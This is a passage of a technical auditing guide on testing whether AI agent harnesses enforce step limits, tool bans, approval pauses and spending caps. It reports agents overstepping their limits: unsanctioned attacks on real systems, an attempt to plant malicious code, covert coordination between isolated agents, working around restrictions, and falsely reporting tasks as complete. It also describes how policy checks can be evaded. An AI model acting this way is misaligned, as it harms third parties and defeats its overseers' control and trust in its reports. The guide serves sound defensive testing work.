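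A hook that runs for every tool, and refuses any tool it has no rule for, would have avoided Eisele's first mistake. But somebody has to write a rule for each tool the agent legitimately needs, including tools added to the product later. For a file that must not change, it is simpler to have the operating system make it read-only for the agent's account, which blocks changes whichever tool the agent uses.

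### Capability and authority

An agent's capability is everything it can bring about, by any route. Its authority is what the people entitled to decide have permitted it to do. A tool restriction is meant to keep capability within authority. If capability is wider than authority, the agent can do something nobody permitted even when every check works as designed.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

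No agent escaped the sandbox or tried to. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities. An auditor who tested only whether the sandbox held would have passed it. But there was no technical limit on what the agents could do with their internet access, and nobody had told them not to use it against real people. AISI says such instructions hadn't previously seemed necessary, and that it had accepted the risk of open access for earlier models and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

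Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 17 of the 19 actions came from Claude Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs, and the remaining 44 runs had none. These figures don't carry over to ordinary use, because the task was very hard and an error in the prompt led the agent in some runs to believe that it couldn't succeed within the intended scope. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left in public. But some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so the faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation.

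Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which Claude had internet access by mistake during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude's prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to real systems. This is an enforcement gap in the strict sense, because people intended a definite limit and no software applied it. AISI's agents, by contrast, had exactly the access that AISI meant to give them, and the mistake was the decision to grant it.

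Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted, ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic judges that these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier incidents. The form is perhaps the clearest example of an agent being able to do something it had no authority to do. A public website accepts a form from anyone who fills it in, so there was no reason for the site or the agent's tools to block the submission.

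Such actions can go unnoticed for a long time because nothing fails when they happen. One of the four cybersecurity incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search had missed the set of transcripts that contained it. At AISI, the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and the security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The team noticed the traffic through general network monitoring, and nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself.

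Both organisations responded by restricting what their agents could access. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. AISI is adding finer network controls and will require evaluators to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It also concluded that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

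The shop can ask for the same kind of justification. If its agent needs the internet only to look up parcels on two couriers' websites, the sandbox can permit those two addresses and block the rest. An auditor can test for permissions that the agent has but doesn't need, which give it capabilities nobody decided to grant.

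## What happens when a limit is reached

Even if the harness counts the shop's tool calls correctly and detects the 21st, it can still fail to stop anything, depending on how the developer configured it to respond and what the agent's tools are doing at that moment.

### Six ways to respond

The harness might refuse one call, end the run, pause for a person's approval, cancel the run, time out, or only give a warning. In each case, it should guarantee something different about actions already under way.

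| Response | What should be true afterwards |
|---|---|
| Refuse one call | That call has no effect. Other calls in the same turn may still run. |
| End the run | No new model request or tool call starts. The harness kills calls under way or lets them finish, and records which. |
| Pause for approval | The action awaiting approval has no effect before the decision, and none after a rejection. |
| Cancel | Once the harness reports the cancellation, nothing more from the run takes effect. |
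| Time out | The same, or the harness reports that the action is still running and keeps track of it. |
| Warn | Nothing changes unless somebody reads the warning and acts. |

None of these can undo an effect that has already happened, such as an email that has left the shop's server.

A warning alone may not stop a run, as OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) recounts that agents meant to be isolated from one another used a shared software repository as a message board. Monitoring flagged the activity, but its significance wasn't apparent and the run continued. Halting the experiments and wiping the repository didn't end the problem. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, and about 700 agents then joined the attack on Hugging Face. Ending a run doesn't restrict later runs, which may have the same access.

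A harness can also report that it has stopped a command when the command is still running. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes tests of Crewroom, a desktop harness that Joshi built. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command. Crewroom immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to completion in all three trials. In another test, Crewroom reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command completed and held up the run for 45 seconds.

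Joshi recommends that when a harness refuses a call, its message to the model should name who or what refused and state that the action did not happen, because a bare "denied" can lead the model to retry or look for a workaround. If a person stops the run while an approval request is open, the harness may report to the model that the person refused the action, even though nobody had decided on the request.

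### The contract behind a stop button

The most thorough measurements of these failures come from Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, published in July. Khan argues that the names and documentation of stop controls imply a contract with four clauses:

1. No gated effect takes place between a pause for approval and the decision.
2. A rejected effect never takes place.
3. When a run resumes after a pause, each effect happens at most once.
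4. Once the caller has seen a cancellation or timeout, no further effect of the run takes place.

An effect takes place at its commit point, the moment after which the tool can't undo it. A payment tool that is still preparing its request hasn't reached this point, so it can keep computing after a cancellation without breaking the contract.

Khan tested six frameworks with probes that use no language model. Each probe is roughly the smallest workflow that could show a particular failure, and its tools are ordinary functions that write a line to a log at the commit point. Khan defined what would count as a violation before running each probe. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, the parallel actions are tool calls in one model turn, so a script supplied that turn. The results therefore don't depend on any model's behaviour. They were the same in at least three separate environments.

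| Framework and version | Parallel action happens during an approval pause | Earlier action repeats on resume | Action happens after cancellation | Action happens after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
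| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No gate to test | Not tested | Yes | No, but it happens past the deadline |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How each failure happens

All five frameworks with an approval gate failed the pause test. LangGraph.js is a JavaScript port of LangGraph, so the five represent four independent designs. CrewAI asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run.

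Suppose the shop now allows refunds with a manager's approval. In one turn, the agent asks to issue a refund and to send an email telling the customer the money is on its way. Only the branch with the approval step pauses, so the email goes out while the refund waits for the manager. If the manager then rejects the refund, the customer has already been told it was coming.

Khan examined this failure more closely by running 1,000 random workflows through LangGraph. All 577 actions that were parallel to the approval gate and in the same super-step ran during the pause. A manager could not have stopped them by responding faster, because they finished before LangGraph returned control to anyone who could reject them. None of the 331 parallel actions in later super-steps ran during the pause, and neither did any of the 363 actions that came after the gate on its own branch.

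When a paused LangGraph agent resumes, LangGraph runs the paused function again from its beginning, as LangChain documents, so any action before the pause is repeated. If the function sends a customer an email and then asks for approval, the customer gets the email twice. In the forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer who wants the code before the pause to run exactly once asks for a supported way to detect a resume, to avoid splitting each function in two. Three of the other frameworks keep the results of completed work and don't repeat it.

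Cancellation often fails because the harness stops waiting for a tool without stopping the tool itself. In LangGraph's Python version, cancelling a run stops a tool written as an asynchronous function. The same tool on a worker thread, which runs alongside the main program, keeps running and completes its action. In the JavaScript version, even the asynchronous tool keeps running. Whether a cancel button works can depend on how the programmer wrote the tool, which the person pressing it can't know.

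The frameworks differ most on timeouts. CrewAI doesn't report a timeout until the work has finished, so the caller waits past the deadline and the action happens anyway. OpenAI's SDK doesn't allow timeouts on synchronous tools because it couldn't interrupt them. This is inconvenient for developers but better than a timeout that doesn't work. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no run timeout in these versions, so Khan set one using the programming language's built-in features.

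Khan ran the same probes on Temporal, a platform that records each completed step so that an interrupted workflow can continue. Temporal didn't repeat actions on resume, but the other three failures still occurred. However, a tool that regularly reported back to Temporal did stop when cancelled.

### How often models trigger the pause failure

Khan then connected real models to LangGraph. Each of four models attempted each of three tasks 100 times. A consequential action went ahead during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek's chat model for none.

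These figures mainly reflect how often models request several tools in one turn, and Khan used three tasks that tended to produce such requests. Whenever a model requested the consequential action together with a harmless look-up, the experiment put the action on a branch beside the approval step, and the action ran without approval every time, as the probes would predict. If a developer puts the approval step before the action, LangGraph should hold the action and let only the look-ups go ahead.

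On ordinary benchmark tasks, models usually requested changes one at a time. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools on τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark that Reddy and colleagues used. The model requested changes in 71 of those turns, and never requested a look-up in the same turn. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of the 52 turns where it requested any, and Claude never did.

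The habit depends on the task, though. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent parts, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both actions in one turn in all 500 runs. Refunding a customer and writing to them is a job of this kind. In τ-bench's reference solutions, 45 of 115 retail tasks require at least two changes. A shop that relies on its model to make changes one at a time has at best an instructed limit, and may not have written the instruction.

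### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a small separate program that every tool must ask before it acts. A request contains the run's identifier, a key that names the action, and a flag for whether the action needs approval. SoundGate goes through these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If SoundGate has already released an action with this run and key, refuse it as a duplicate.
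3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

When every action went through SoundGate, the failures disappeared in all six frameworks, and none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. SoundGate doesn't seem to interfere with legitimate work. In 20 τ-bench episodes where approval was immediate, it released all 20 changes the agent requested, with a typical delay of about a millisecond.

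The fourth rule depends on what the developer has flagged. SoundGate keeps no record of whether a run as a whole is paused, so it holds the shop's email only if emails are flagged as needing approval. Without the flag, it would release the email while the manager was still considering the refund.

The guarantee also depends on complete mediation, meaning that every tool action must go through SoundGate. Khan regards finding every tool that bypasses it in a real codebase as the real difficulty of adopting it. The operating system can let tools connect only to SoundGate, so that a tool the developer forgot fails with an error instead of acting unchecked. A released payment then needs a route to the payment service that the agent's other tools can't use. Writing to shared files doesn't require a network connection, so it needs a separate restriction.

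Even with every tool covered, SoundGate can't stop an action it has already permitted. If a manager cancels the run just after the payment tool gets permission, the payment may still go through, which leaves a small gap in the fourth clause. If the tool crashes after getting permission but before paying, SoundGate refuses the retry as a duplicate. Refusing retries prevents double refunds but may leave the customer with none, so somebody has to check with the payment service.

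### Whether anyone promised this

Framework developers could reply that they never promised any of the four clauses. Khan concedes that the contract is only implied and leaves the maintainers to decide whether each gap is a bug. Part of the evidence for the contract is the wording of LangChain's *Interrupts*, which describes an interrupt as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". A reader could easily take this to mean that the whole graph pauses. LangGraph's maintainers also have an open issue about the missing barrier when several interrupts are pending at once. Khan found no framework documentation warning that parallel actions continue during a pause.

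The objection is fair for repeated actions, since LangChain states plainly that code before the pause runs again. It is also partly fair for the pause itself. Khan gives the example of a refund that requires approval, which operators expect not to happen until someone approves it. LangGraph met that expectation in the random workflows, where it held every action that was behind a gate. The probes contradict the broader expectation that nothing else with consequences happens in the meantime.

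An auditor is checking the company's claim, so they don't have to settle what the frameworks promised. A company using LangGraph can truthfully claim "No refund without approval" if every refund is behind a gate. But the claim "The agent does nothing while it waits for approval" was false in all five frameworks with a gate.

Khan didn't test the Claude Agent SDK. Anthropic says the SDK runs tools that make changes one at a time by default, which should make the pause failure less likely. But if the email comes before the refund in the same turn, it may still go out before the approval request appears. If a developer mistakenly marks a custom email tool as read-only, the SDK may also run it in parallel with other tools, which removes the protection of the default.

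### When another agent has already used the result

Cancelling an agent does not stop other agents from using output they have already read. If a shop cancels a subagent that misread the refund rules, the main agent may already be acting on the subagent's answer.

Zhan and colleagues measured this in a smart-home service where an assistant controlled a desk lamp using a schedule that contained an error. An alert flagged the schedule 15 seconds after the assistant had started work. The assistant had already read the schedule by then, so when the schedule was blocked, the assistant still sent 13 wrong lamp commands per run, as many as with no intervention. Blocking all device commands prevented the wrong commands but also shut down an automation that had never used the schedule.

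Their own system, Airlock, records what each agent has read and blocks only the actions that depend on the faulty output. It stopped every wrong lamp command that could still be prevented and let the automation send all 10 of its own commands. However, in the experiment, Airlock received an alert that correctly named the source of the error. In practice, someone first has to find that source.

### Spending caps that act late

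Spending can exceed a cap even when the cap works as designed. The Claude Agent SDK calculates a response's cost from the token usage reported with it, so the cost is known only when the response arrives. Anthropic warns that spending can exceed the cap by the cost of the response that crosses it, plus whatever any running subagents spend before they stop.

Suppose the shop caps each ticket at $5.00 and the agent has spent $4.99. The agent is still under the cap, so the harness sends another request, which costs $0.40. Three subagents are also running, and each spends another $0.30 before it stops. The total is $4.99 + $0.40 + 3 × $0.30 = $6.29, or 26% over the cap. To keep the total within $5.00, the shop would have to lower the cap by at least the largest possible overshoot, which is $1.30 here.

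Since version 2.1.217 of Claude Code, the SDK also refuses to start new subagents once spending reaches the cap, and it stops those running in the background. Earlier versions do neither, so an auditor should check which version is installed. They should also check whether the harness still runs tool calls requested in the response that crossed the cap. The cap counts only model costs, so a $5.00 cap wouldn't prevent an agent from issuing a $500 refund.

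A spending cap also depends on correct prices. Joshi recommends that a harness not start a capped run if it has no price for the model, since a harness that treats an unknown price as zero would never reach the cap. Crewroom passed this test. Failed and repeated requests must also count toward the cap if the provider bills for them.

### When an unfinished run looks finished

An agent that reaches its cap may have done only part of its task. The shop's agent might pay a refund and run out of turns before writing to the customer. If the shop's software then marks the ticket as resolved, nobody will write to the customer about the refund.

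The Claude Agent SDK makes this mistake fairly easy to avoid. When a run reaches a limit, the SDK labels the result `error_max_turns` or `error_max_budget_usd`, and it includes final text only if the run succeeded. In a single run, the SDK also raises an error and the process exits with a nonzero code, which other software recognises as a failure. A session that accepts further messages stays open after most errors, so the shop's code has to handle the error result itself.

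The success label shows only that the loop ended normally. The model may still have declined the request or reached its output limit, which a separate field, `stop_reason`, records. Neither field shows whether the work is correct. In Dhuri's experiment, Codex CLI reported tasks as complete even when most of the hidden tests failed.

When the connection closed before the model had signalled the end of its reply, Crewroom displayed and stored the partial reply as complete and exited with code 0, which means success. It also exited with code 0 after the Ctrl-C test, so a script that checked only the exit code would have counted both runs as finished. Joshi's rule is that every run should end with exactly one recorded reason, which the harness should show whenever the run didn't finish normally.

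A crash is harder to record, because the harness may have no record of whether the last action happened. The Claude Agent SDK's final result after a crash may show a cost of zero, so a company that adds up costs from these results could miss what the run spent. Joshi recommends recording the outcome of a tool call interrupted by a crash as unknown and telling the model to check before repeating it. In the shop, the next agent to pick up the ticket would then look up whether the refund went through before requesting another.

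## How to test for the gap

*LogicHunter* (2026), a paper on finding bugs in agent frameworks, points out that the frameworks are conventional software with much the same defects as any other. An auditor can therefore test a harness like any other program, by feeding it the model outputs most likely to break it. The auditor doesn't have to wait for an agent to misbehave to find out whether the harness enforces a limit.

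The procedure has six steps:

1. List every limit in the prompts, documents and settings, with its unit, scope and value.
2. Name the component that enforces each limit. If there is none, record the limit as instructed only.
3. Inspect the code and configuration of that component.
4. Replace the model with a script that requests what the limit forbids.
5. Show that the same request succeeds when the rules allow it.
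6. Read the result from the disk or the service where the effect would appear, and ignore the agent's own report.

The shop's support agent is again the example. Its settings and test results here are fictional.

### Listing the limits and predicting the results

Limits can appear in tool descriptions, subagent definitions, staff handbooks and contracts as well as in the system prompt. The auditor should copy the exact wording of each one, because two versions of the same limit may differ. For example, the shop's prompt allows 20 steps per ticket, its handbook allows 20 actions, and its settings file allows 20 model calls. When the auditor asks which one the shop means, it settles on 20 model calls, including those of subagents. The refund ban is in the prompt, and a letter to the payment processor states that the agent cannot issue refunds.

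For each limit, the auditor asks the developer which piece of software would refuse the action and what the refusal would look like. For the step limit, the developer names a counter that the harness stores with the ticket and checks before each model call. For the refund ban, the developer can name only the system prompt, so the auditor records the ban as instructed only. This entry is provisional because the payment key might lack refund rights by accident.

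The auditor traces the code from the model's output to the effect and looks for ways around the check. For example, the shop's main loop uses the counter, but subagents start from a library function that calls the model directly. A scanner such as IAL-SCAN can help find loops like this one. Reading the code won't reveal everything, though. It would have shown that Eisele had attached his hook to `write_file`, but not that the agent would use a different tool.

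Before running any tests, the auditor predicts in writing that the main agent will stop after 20 calls, a subagent will carry on, and a refund will go through. If any prediction is wrong, the auditor has misunderstood some part of the harness, even if the result is reassuring.

### A model that always breaks the rule

In a scripted-model test, a short program replaces the language model. The harness sends the program the conversation as usual, but the program ignores it and requests another tool call or the forbidden tool.

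In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) describe how they test agents at BMW and Amazon Web Services using scripted model responses. They replace the model with an object that accepts the same requests and returns responses from a prepared list. In a test of a driver-assistance agent, scripted responses lead the conversation through a vehicle diagnosis. The test then switches to the real model and checks whether the agent books an appointment for winter tyres. Kohl and colleagues use the technique to check whether an agent calls the right tools, but an auditor can also use it to make an agent call tools it isn't allowed to use.

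Leaving the harness's code untouched is better still, because the auditor then tests the same software that the company runs. Joshi changed only the address to which Crewroom sends its model requests, redirecting them to a small local program.

For a cap of 20 model calls, the auditor needs three scripts.

| Script | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Requests a look-up 18 times, then writes a closing reply | The run finishes normally after 19 model calls |
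| Requests a look-up 19 times, then writes a closing reply | The run finishes normally after 20 model calls |
| Requests a look-up every time | The harness ends the run, and the script never receives a 21st request |

The two shorter scripts are necessary because a harness that ended every run after 10 calls would also never make a 21st. Testing on both sides of the limit also catches an off-by-one error, where the code checks whether the count is greater than 20 instead of whether it has reached 20. The auditor should note whether the harness runs the tool call in the 20th response, since that call could have consequences.

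The script counts the requests it receives, so the result doesn't depend on the counter being tested. The harness's own display can be wrong. When Joshi simulated an overloaded provider, Crewroom sent 18 requests for one step, but the screen never showed more than "try 2 of 10".

A simple loop won't reveal every way past the cap, so the auditor also needs to run variations of it. One script requests four look-ups in every response, which shows whether the cap limits tool calls or only model calls. Another has the main agent start a subagent, then answers every request from the subagent with one more tool call. The auditor has to cap this test at, say, 200 calls, because the harness may never stop it. To test resumed sessions, the auditor kills a run after 15 calls, restarts it, and sees whether the harness allows five more calls or another 20. If the counter can expire, as LiteLLM's does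 after an hour by default, the auditor should wait for it to expire before restarting.

Retries need their own tests. Joshi warns that code that continues after an error may skip the step counter, so the run never reaches its limit. Crewroom's main function has 62 places where it leaves or restarts a loop. In testing, 65 recorded scenarios reached only 16 of them, while 150 scripted failures reached 61. A script that always returns well-formed responses could therefore miss most of the code that decides whether a run continues. The auditor's script should also return server errors and empty, truncated and malformed responses.

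To test a tool ban, the script requests the tool by name with valid arguments, even if the tool isn't on the list the harness sends to the model. The auditor repeats the request from a subagent and in the same response as a permitted call, then tries the other ways to get the same effect. In the shop, that means requesting a refund from the payment service with a shell command.

Most of these tests need only one run because they are scripts, like Khan's probes, and don't depend on what a model happens to do, but tests that depend on timing need many runs. One of Joshi's tests of the stop button failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi never found out why.

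### A refusal for the wrong reason

If the harness rejects a call to `issue_refund`, the cause may be something other than the ban, such as an invalid order number or a payment service outage. The auditor therefore sends the same request to an otherwise identical copy of the system with the rule switched off.

| Rule on | Rule off | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| No refund | Refund | The rule prevents the refund |
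| No refund | No refund | Something else prevents it, or the test is broken |
| Refund | Refund | The rule has no effect on this route |

Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, found a misleading refusal in Oathpost, a system Shaw built to check agents' tool calls against a policy. Oathpost can check a call inside the agent's program, in front of an MCP server, on the network, or in a coding agent's hook. In one test, the policy allowed a search to return at most 100 results, and the agent asked for 10³⁰. At three of the four points, Oathpost consulted the policy and denied the call. The hook refused the call without consulting the policy, because it couldn't process such a large number.

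If Oathpost was set to refuse calls when a check fails, it refused this call, and an auditor could have mistaken that for enforcement. By default, though, it continues after a failed check, so the hook didn't stop the call. Any whole number of 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion) or more made the check fail, so under the default setting an agent could avoid the policy by writing a large number. Shaw's 186 prepared test cases missed the defect, but it turned up in five of 1,360 further cases that a program had generated from unusual values.

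An auditor who tested this hook only with an extremely large number, in a session set to refuse, would have passed it. Requests for 100 and 101 results test the rule itself. It also helps to read the recorded reason for a refusal, but in this case no decision was recorded.

The test also has to be able to fail. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) describes how researchers checked a harness's validators by making seven copies of a valid run and breaking one requirement in each. The validators caught all seven, and in each case only the validator for the broken requirement reported a failure. The shop's auditor can do something similar by raising the counter's limit to 21 in a copy of the harness. The script that never closes should now receive a 21st request. If it doesn't, something other than the counter is ending the run.

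Shaw did this on a larger scale, making 350 small changes to the code that evaluates the policy. Of the changed versions that loaded, 25% showed no sign of the change in any test case. Some of those changes may not have affected the program's behaviour, so the share of real faults missed is probably lower.

### Reading the result where it happens

The auditor checks the systems the agent could have changed, because the agent and the harness may both misreport what happened. Crewroom, for example, reported that it had aborted a command that was still running. To check for a refund, the auditor looks in the payment service's own list of transactions. For a file, the auditor compares its contents before and after the run, and for an email, the auditor looks in the recipient's mailbox.

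In Shaw's tests, a stand-in for the real tool recorded whether it had run, and a second recorder captured the exact request that each check sent to the policy. Shaw deliberately broke the checks so that they dropped a call's arguments before requesting a decision. In 97 of 217 cases the decision did not change, so only the recorded request revealed the fault. Similarly, if a rule such as "no refund over $20" never received the amount and refused whenever the amount was missing, it would pass a test with a $500 refund.

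The auditor should also check more than once. In 15 of 88 Crewroom runs, Joshi found that processes tools had started were still running one second after the harness exited. If the shop has a nightly payment job, its auditor has to check again the next morning.

### Why one experiment is not enough

Suppose the auditor runs the real agent with its real tools on 500 tickets and finds no improper refund. The model may have obeyed the prompt, or the software may have blocked it. Let *r* be the probability that the model requests an improper refund on a ticket, and *b* the probability that the software blocks the request. If the model asks at most once per ticket, the probability of an improper refund is

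*r* × (1 − *b*).

The 500 tickets give an estimate of this product but not of either factor. If the shop had unknowingly relied on the old model to follow instructions, a new model could start issuing refunds the day the shop installs it.

To test enforcement alone, the auditor uses a scripted model that requests the refund every time, whatever the prompt says. This sets *r* to 1, so the outcome depends only on the software. To test obedience alone, the auditor sets *b* to 0 by letting the live model call a copy of the forbidden tool. The copy has the same name, description and arguments as `issue_refund`. It records each call and returns a plausible confirmation, but pays nothing.

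Researchers already build tools like this. *CART* (2026), a paper on finding weaknesses in language models, gives agents imitation tools for files, email, databases and shell commands that record each call and return a fixed result. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) used 281 imitation tools with the same kind of interface as the production tools. The researchers avoided the live tools because they limit the rate of calls, could change real customers' data, and often have no separate test environment. A language model wrote the replies to fit each scenario. A fixed reply is simpler, but an agent that issues a refund and then looks up the order may see that nothing has changed and try again. Because such retries inflate the number of calls, the auditor should instead count the tickets on which the model called the imitation tool.

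Nothing stops the agent in this experiment, so the auditor first has to close every other route to a real refund, including the shell.

Multiplying the two results gives the combined risk only if the software is equally likely to block every kind of request. An agent that meets a refusal may try another way. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents under restrictions that the operating system enforced. After a review of 200 restricted runs of one agent on two tasks, it attributed the extra cost almost entirely to workarounds, such as building a blocked tool from its source code. These workarounds were within the rules, but an agent that finds another way to install a tool may also find another way to pay a refund. It is therefore also worth running the live model on test accounts, with the limits switched on, to look for routes that the auditor didn't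 think of.

### Testing under the agent's own identity

A test run from a developer's laptop uses the developer's permissions, which may differ from the agent's. *My agents weren't allowed to use the tool I was testing* (Saxton, 2026) describes an example. Saxton had built a new search tool for the agents he runs at home and planned to compare it with the old one over two weeks. Beforehand, he confirmed that the agents' files listed the new tool, that they were instructed to prefer it, and that it returned correct answers when he called it directly.

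On the first day, Saxton started one job the way his jobs normally start, on a schedule and with only a scheduled job's permissions. The agent requested the new tool but didn't have permission to use it, because Saxton had never added it to any list of permitted tools. His direct call had worked because it bypassed the permission layer.

The agents had permission to use the old tool and instructions to fall back on it if the new one was unavailable. Without that scheduled run, the trial would have compared the old tool with itself for two weeks, and the output would have looked fine. The only trace would have been one line in each transcript. Saxton now tests whether an agent can reach a tool by starting the agent the way it starts in real use, with the same permissions. He warns that interactive sessions, subagents and scheduled jobs each have their own permissions, so a pass in one is no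 evidence about the others.

Saxton's agents had too few permissions. Auditors mostly worry about too many, but the same kind of test finds both problems. A restriction can work in a developer's session but be missing from a scheduled job, as happens with the hooks that Claude Code skips in folders nobody has marked as trusted.

Joshi recounts that Crewroom's developers made a similar mistake with their own tests. Crewroom's engine can run directly or through a connection to another process, but the default tests covered only the direct mode. In the other mode, 32 recorded baselines and six test files were failing without anyone noticing.

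The shop's auditor should therefore start the agent from the ticket queue, using the agent's own service account and payment key. With that key, the refund test could move real money. A test-mode key, if the payment service offers one, would be safer but wouldn't show what the real key can do. It would be better for the auditor to buy something from the shop and have the script request a $1 refund on that order.

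### The shop's results

The table shows illustrative results. The auditor took the number of model calls from the script's own count, the look-ups from the order system's log, and the refunds from the payment service.

| Test | Result | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Script closes on call 19 | 19 model calls, normal finish | The harness doesn't stop too early |
| Script closes on call 20 | 20 model calls, normal finish | The harness doesn't stop too early |
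| Script never closes | Run ended after 20 model calls | Enforced |
| Four look-ups in every response | 20 model calls, 80 look-ups | Enforced for model calls only |
| Every second response is malformed | Run ended after 20 model calls | Enforced |
| Run killed after 15 calls and resumed | Five more model calls | Enforced |
| Subagent never closes | 200 subagent calls before the auditor ended the test | Not enforced |
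| Script requests `issue_refund` | $1 refund paid | Not enforced |
| Script requests a refund through the shell | $1 refund paid | Not enforced |
| Live model with a recording copy, 300 tickets asking for a refund | Model called the copy on 3 tickets | Model usually obeys |
| Month-end job | Not run | Not tested |

The 20-call limit holds for the main agent but not for its subagents. The 80 look-ups are consistent with the shop's policy, since the shop had decided to count model calls. They also show that the harness ran the tool calls in the 20th response, because there would have been only 76 look-ups if it had stopped before running them.

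The refund ban exists only as an instruction to the model, so the shop's letter to its payment processor was wrong. The live model broke the ban on 1% of the tickets that asked for a refund. If one ticket in 50 asks for a refund, the shop can expect about 10 improper refunds in 50,000 tickets. This estimate is rough because it is based on only three violations.

The month-end job needs its own row because people can easily mistake an untested limit for a sound one. If Shaw's test program can't test one of the interception points, it reports "INCOMPLETE" rather than reporting the system as consistent, unless the tester explicitly excludes that point.

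Suppose the shop now gives the agent a payment key without refund rights and moves the counter into the function that makes every model call, including those of subagents. When the auditor reruns the scripts, the payment service should refuse both refund requests. The requests themselves are valid, since they produced two $1 refunds in the earlier run. The auditor also checks that the new key can still look up payments. If it can't, the refusals may only mean that the key doesn't work.

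### Finding permissions that the agent doesn't need

The shop could also remove `issue_refund` and the shell if the agent can do its work without them. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, published in September, for answering this sort of question about coding agents. It examines the rules files that these agents read in a project's folder. An attacker who can edit such a file might add an instruction to upload data before starting work.

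Aletheia has a language model translate the requests in the rules file into a list of permissions. For an upload with the program `scp`, these are reading the file to be uploaded, running `scp` and connecting to the destination. Aletheia then runs the agent's task once with every permission and once for each permission with only that one removed, restoring the project to its original state before each run. A list of *n* permissions takes *n* + 1 runs, so the upload example takes four. The instruction to upload stays in the rules file in every run, and only the sandbox changes.

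A permission counts as unnecessary if the agent's work passes the same tests with and without it, and if removing it reduces what the agent can do. The second condition matters because permissions overlap. Removing permission to read one file changes nothing if the agent can still read the whole folder.

Aletheia flagged all 314 rules files that contained attacks and three of 85 harmless ones (3.5%). On the harmless files, it took an average of 44.35 seconds and cost $0.22 per file. Every run used GPT-5.5 and the same task, renaming a function in a small Python program.

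The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Aletheia can flag a file only if the file requests access beyond what the task already provides, so a simpler program that used the same translation and flagged every such file, without running any tasks, would also have caught all 314 attacks. Running the tasks is worthwhile only if it clears harmless files that the simpler program would have flagged, and Shi and colleagues don't report how many such files there were.

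The method also can't prove that a permission is necessary, because an agent may fail a restricted run for some other reason. And even if an agent succeeds when permissions are removed one at a time, it may fail when they are removed together. For instance, an agent with two editing tools can still edit if it loses one, but not if it loses both.

The shop can still run each test ticket once with all five tools and once with each tool removed, which takes six runs per ticket, or 180 for 30 tickets. If the agent resolves all 30 correctly without the shell, the shop has good grounds for removing it, which would also stop the agent from using the shell to issue refunds. The 30 tickets should include unusual ones, or the shop may remove a tool that it needs twice a month. Once the auditor has a list of tools to drop, the tickets need one more run with all of those tools removed.

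### Tests that an auditor can reuse

Davidovich and colleagues released their tests as open-source software called Boundary-Bench. Before an agent starts, Boundary-Bench tries each forbidden operation directly, then tries to get round the restriction, for example through a nested shell or by connecting to a numerical address. It also confirms that permitted operations still work. If a required check fails, the run doesn't count and starts again in a new sandbox. Boundary-Bench covers network access, files and administrator rights, so it could test the shop's sandbox but not its step limit.

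The other published suites are narrower. Shaw's tests are public but written for Oathpost. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) includes scripts that plant violations in a collection of 237 agent definitions and check that the system rejects them. For example, one violation adds a forbidden tool to a read-only agent's definition. The scripts don't test what happens when a running agent calls a forbidden tool.

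Each test case in *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a testing framework for agents written in Java, lists permitted and forbidden tools. The framework's stand-in agent only replays a stored record of tool calls, which the framework then checks. No harness that could block a call is involved, so a pass shows that the framework can recognise a violation, not that anything would prevent one.

*AGENTGUARD* (Chen and Cong, 2025), an older prototype, did test prevention. It had a coding agent propose and run harmful sequences of tool calls, then added sandbox rules and ran the same sequences again. Many attempts to add rules failed because the language model that wrote them referred to file labels that didn't exist. The test covered only one agent, but comparing the same action with and without the rule is a sound method.

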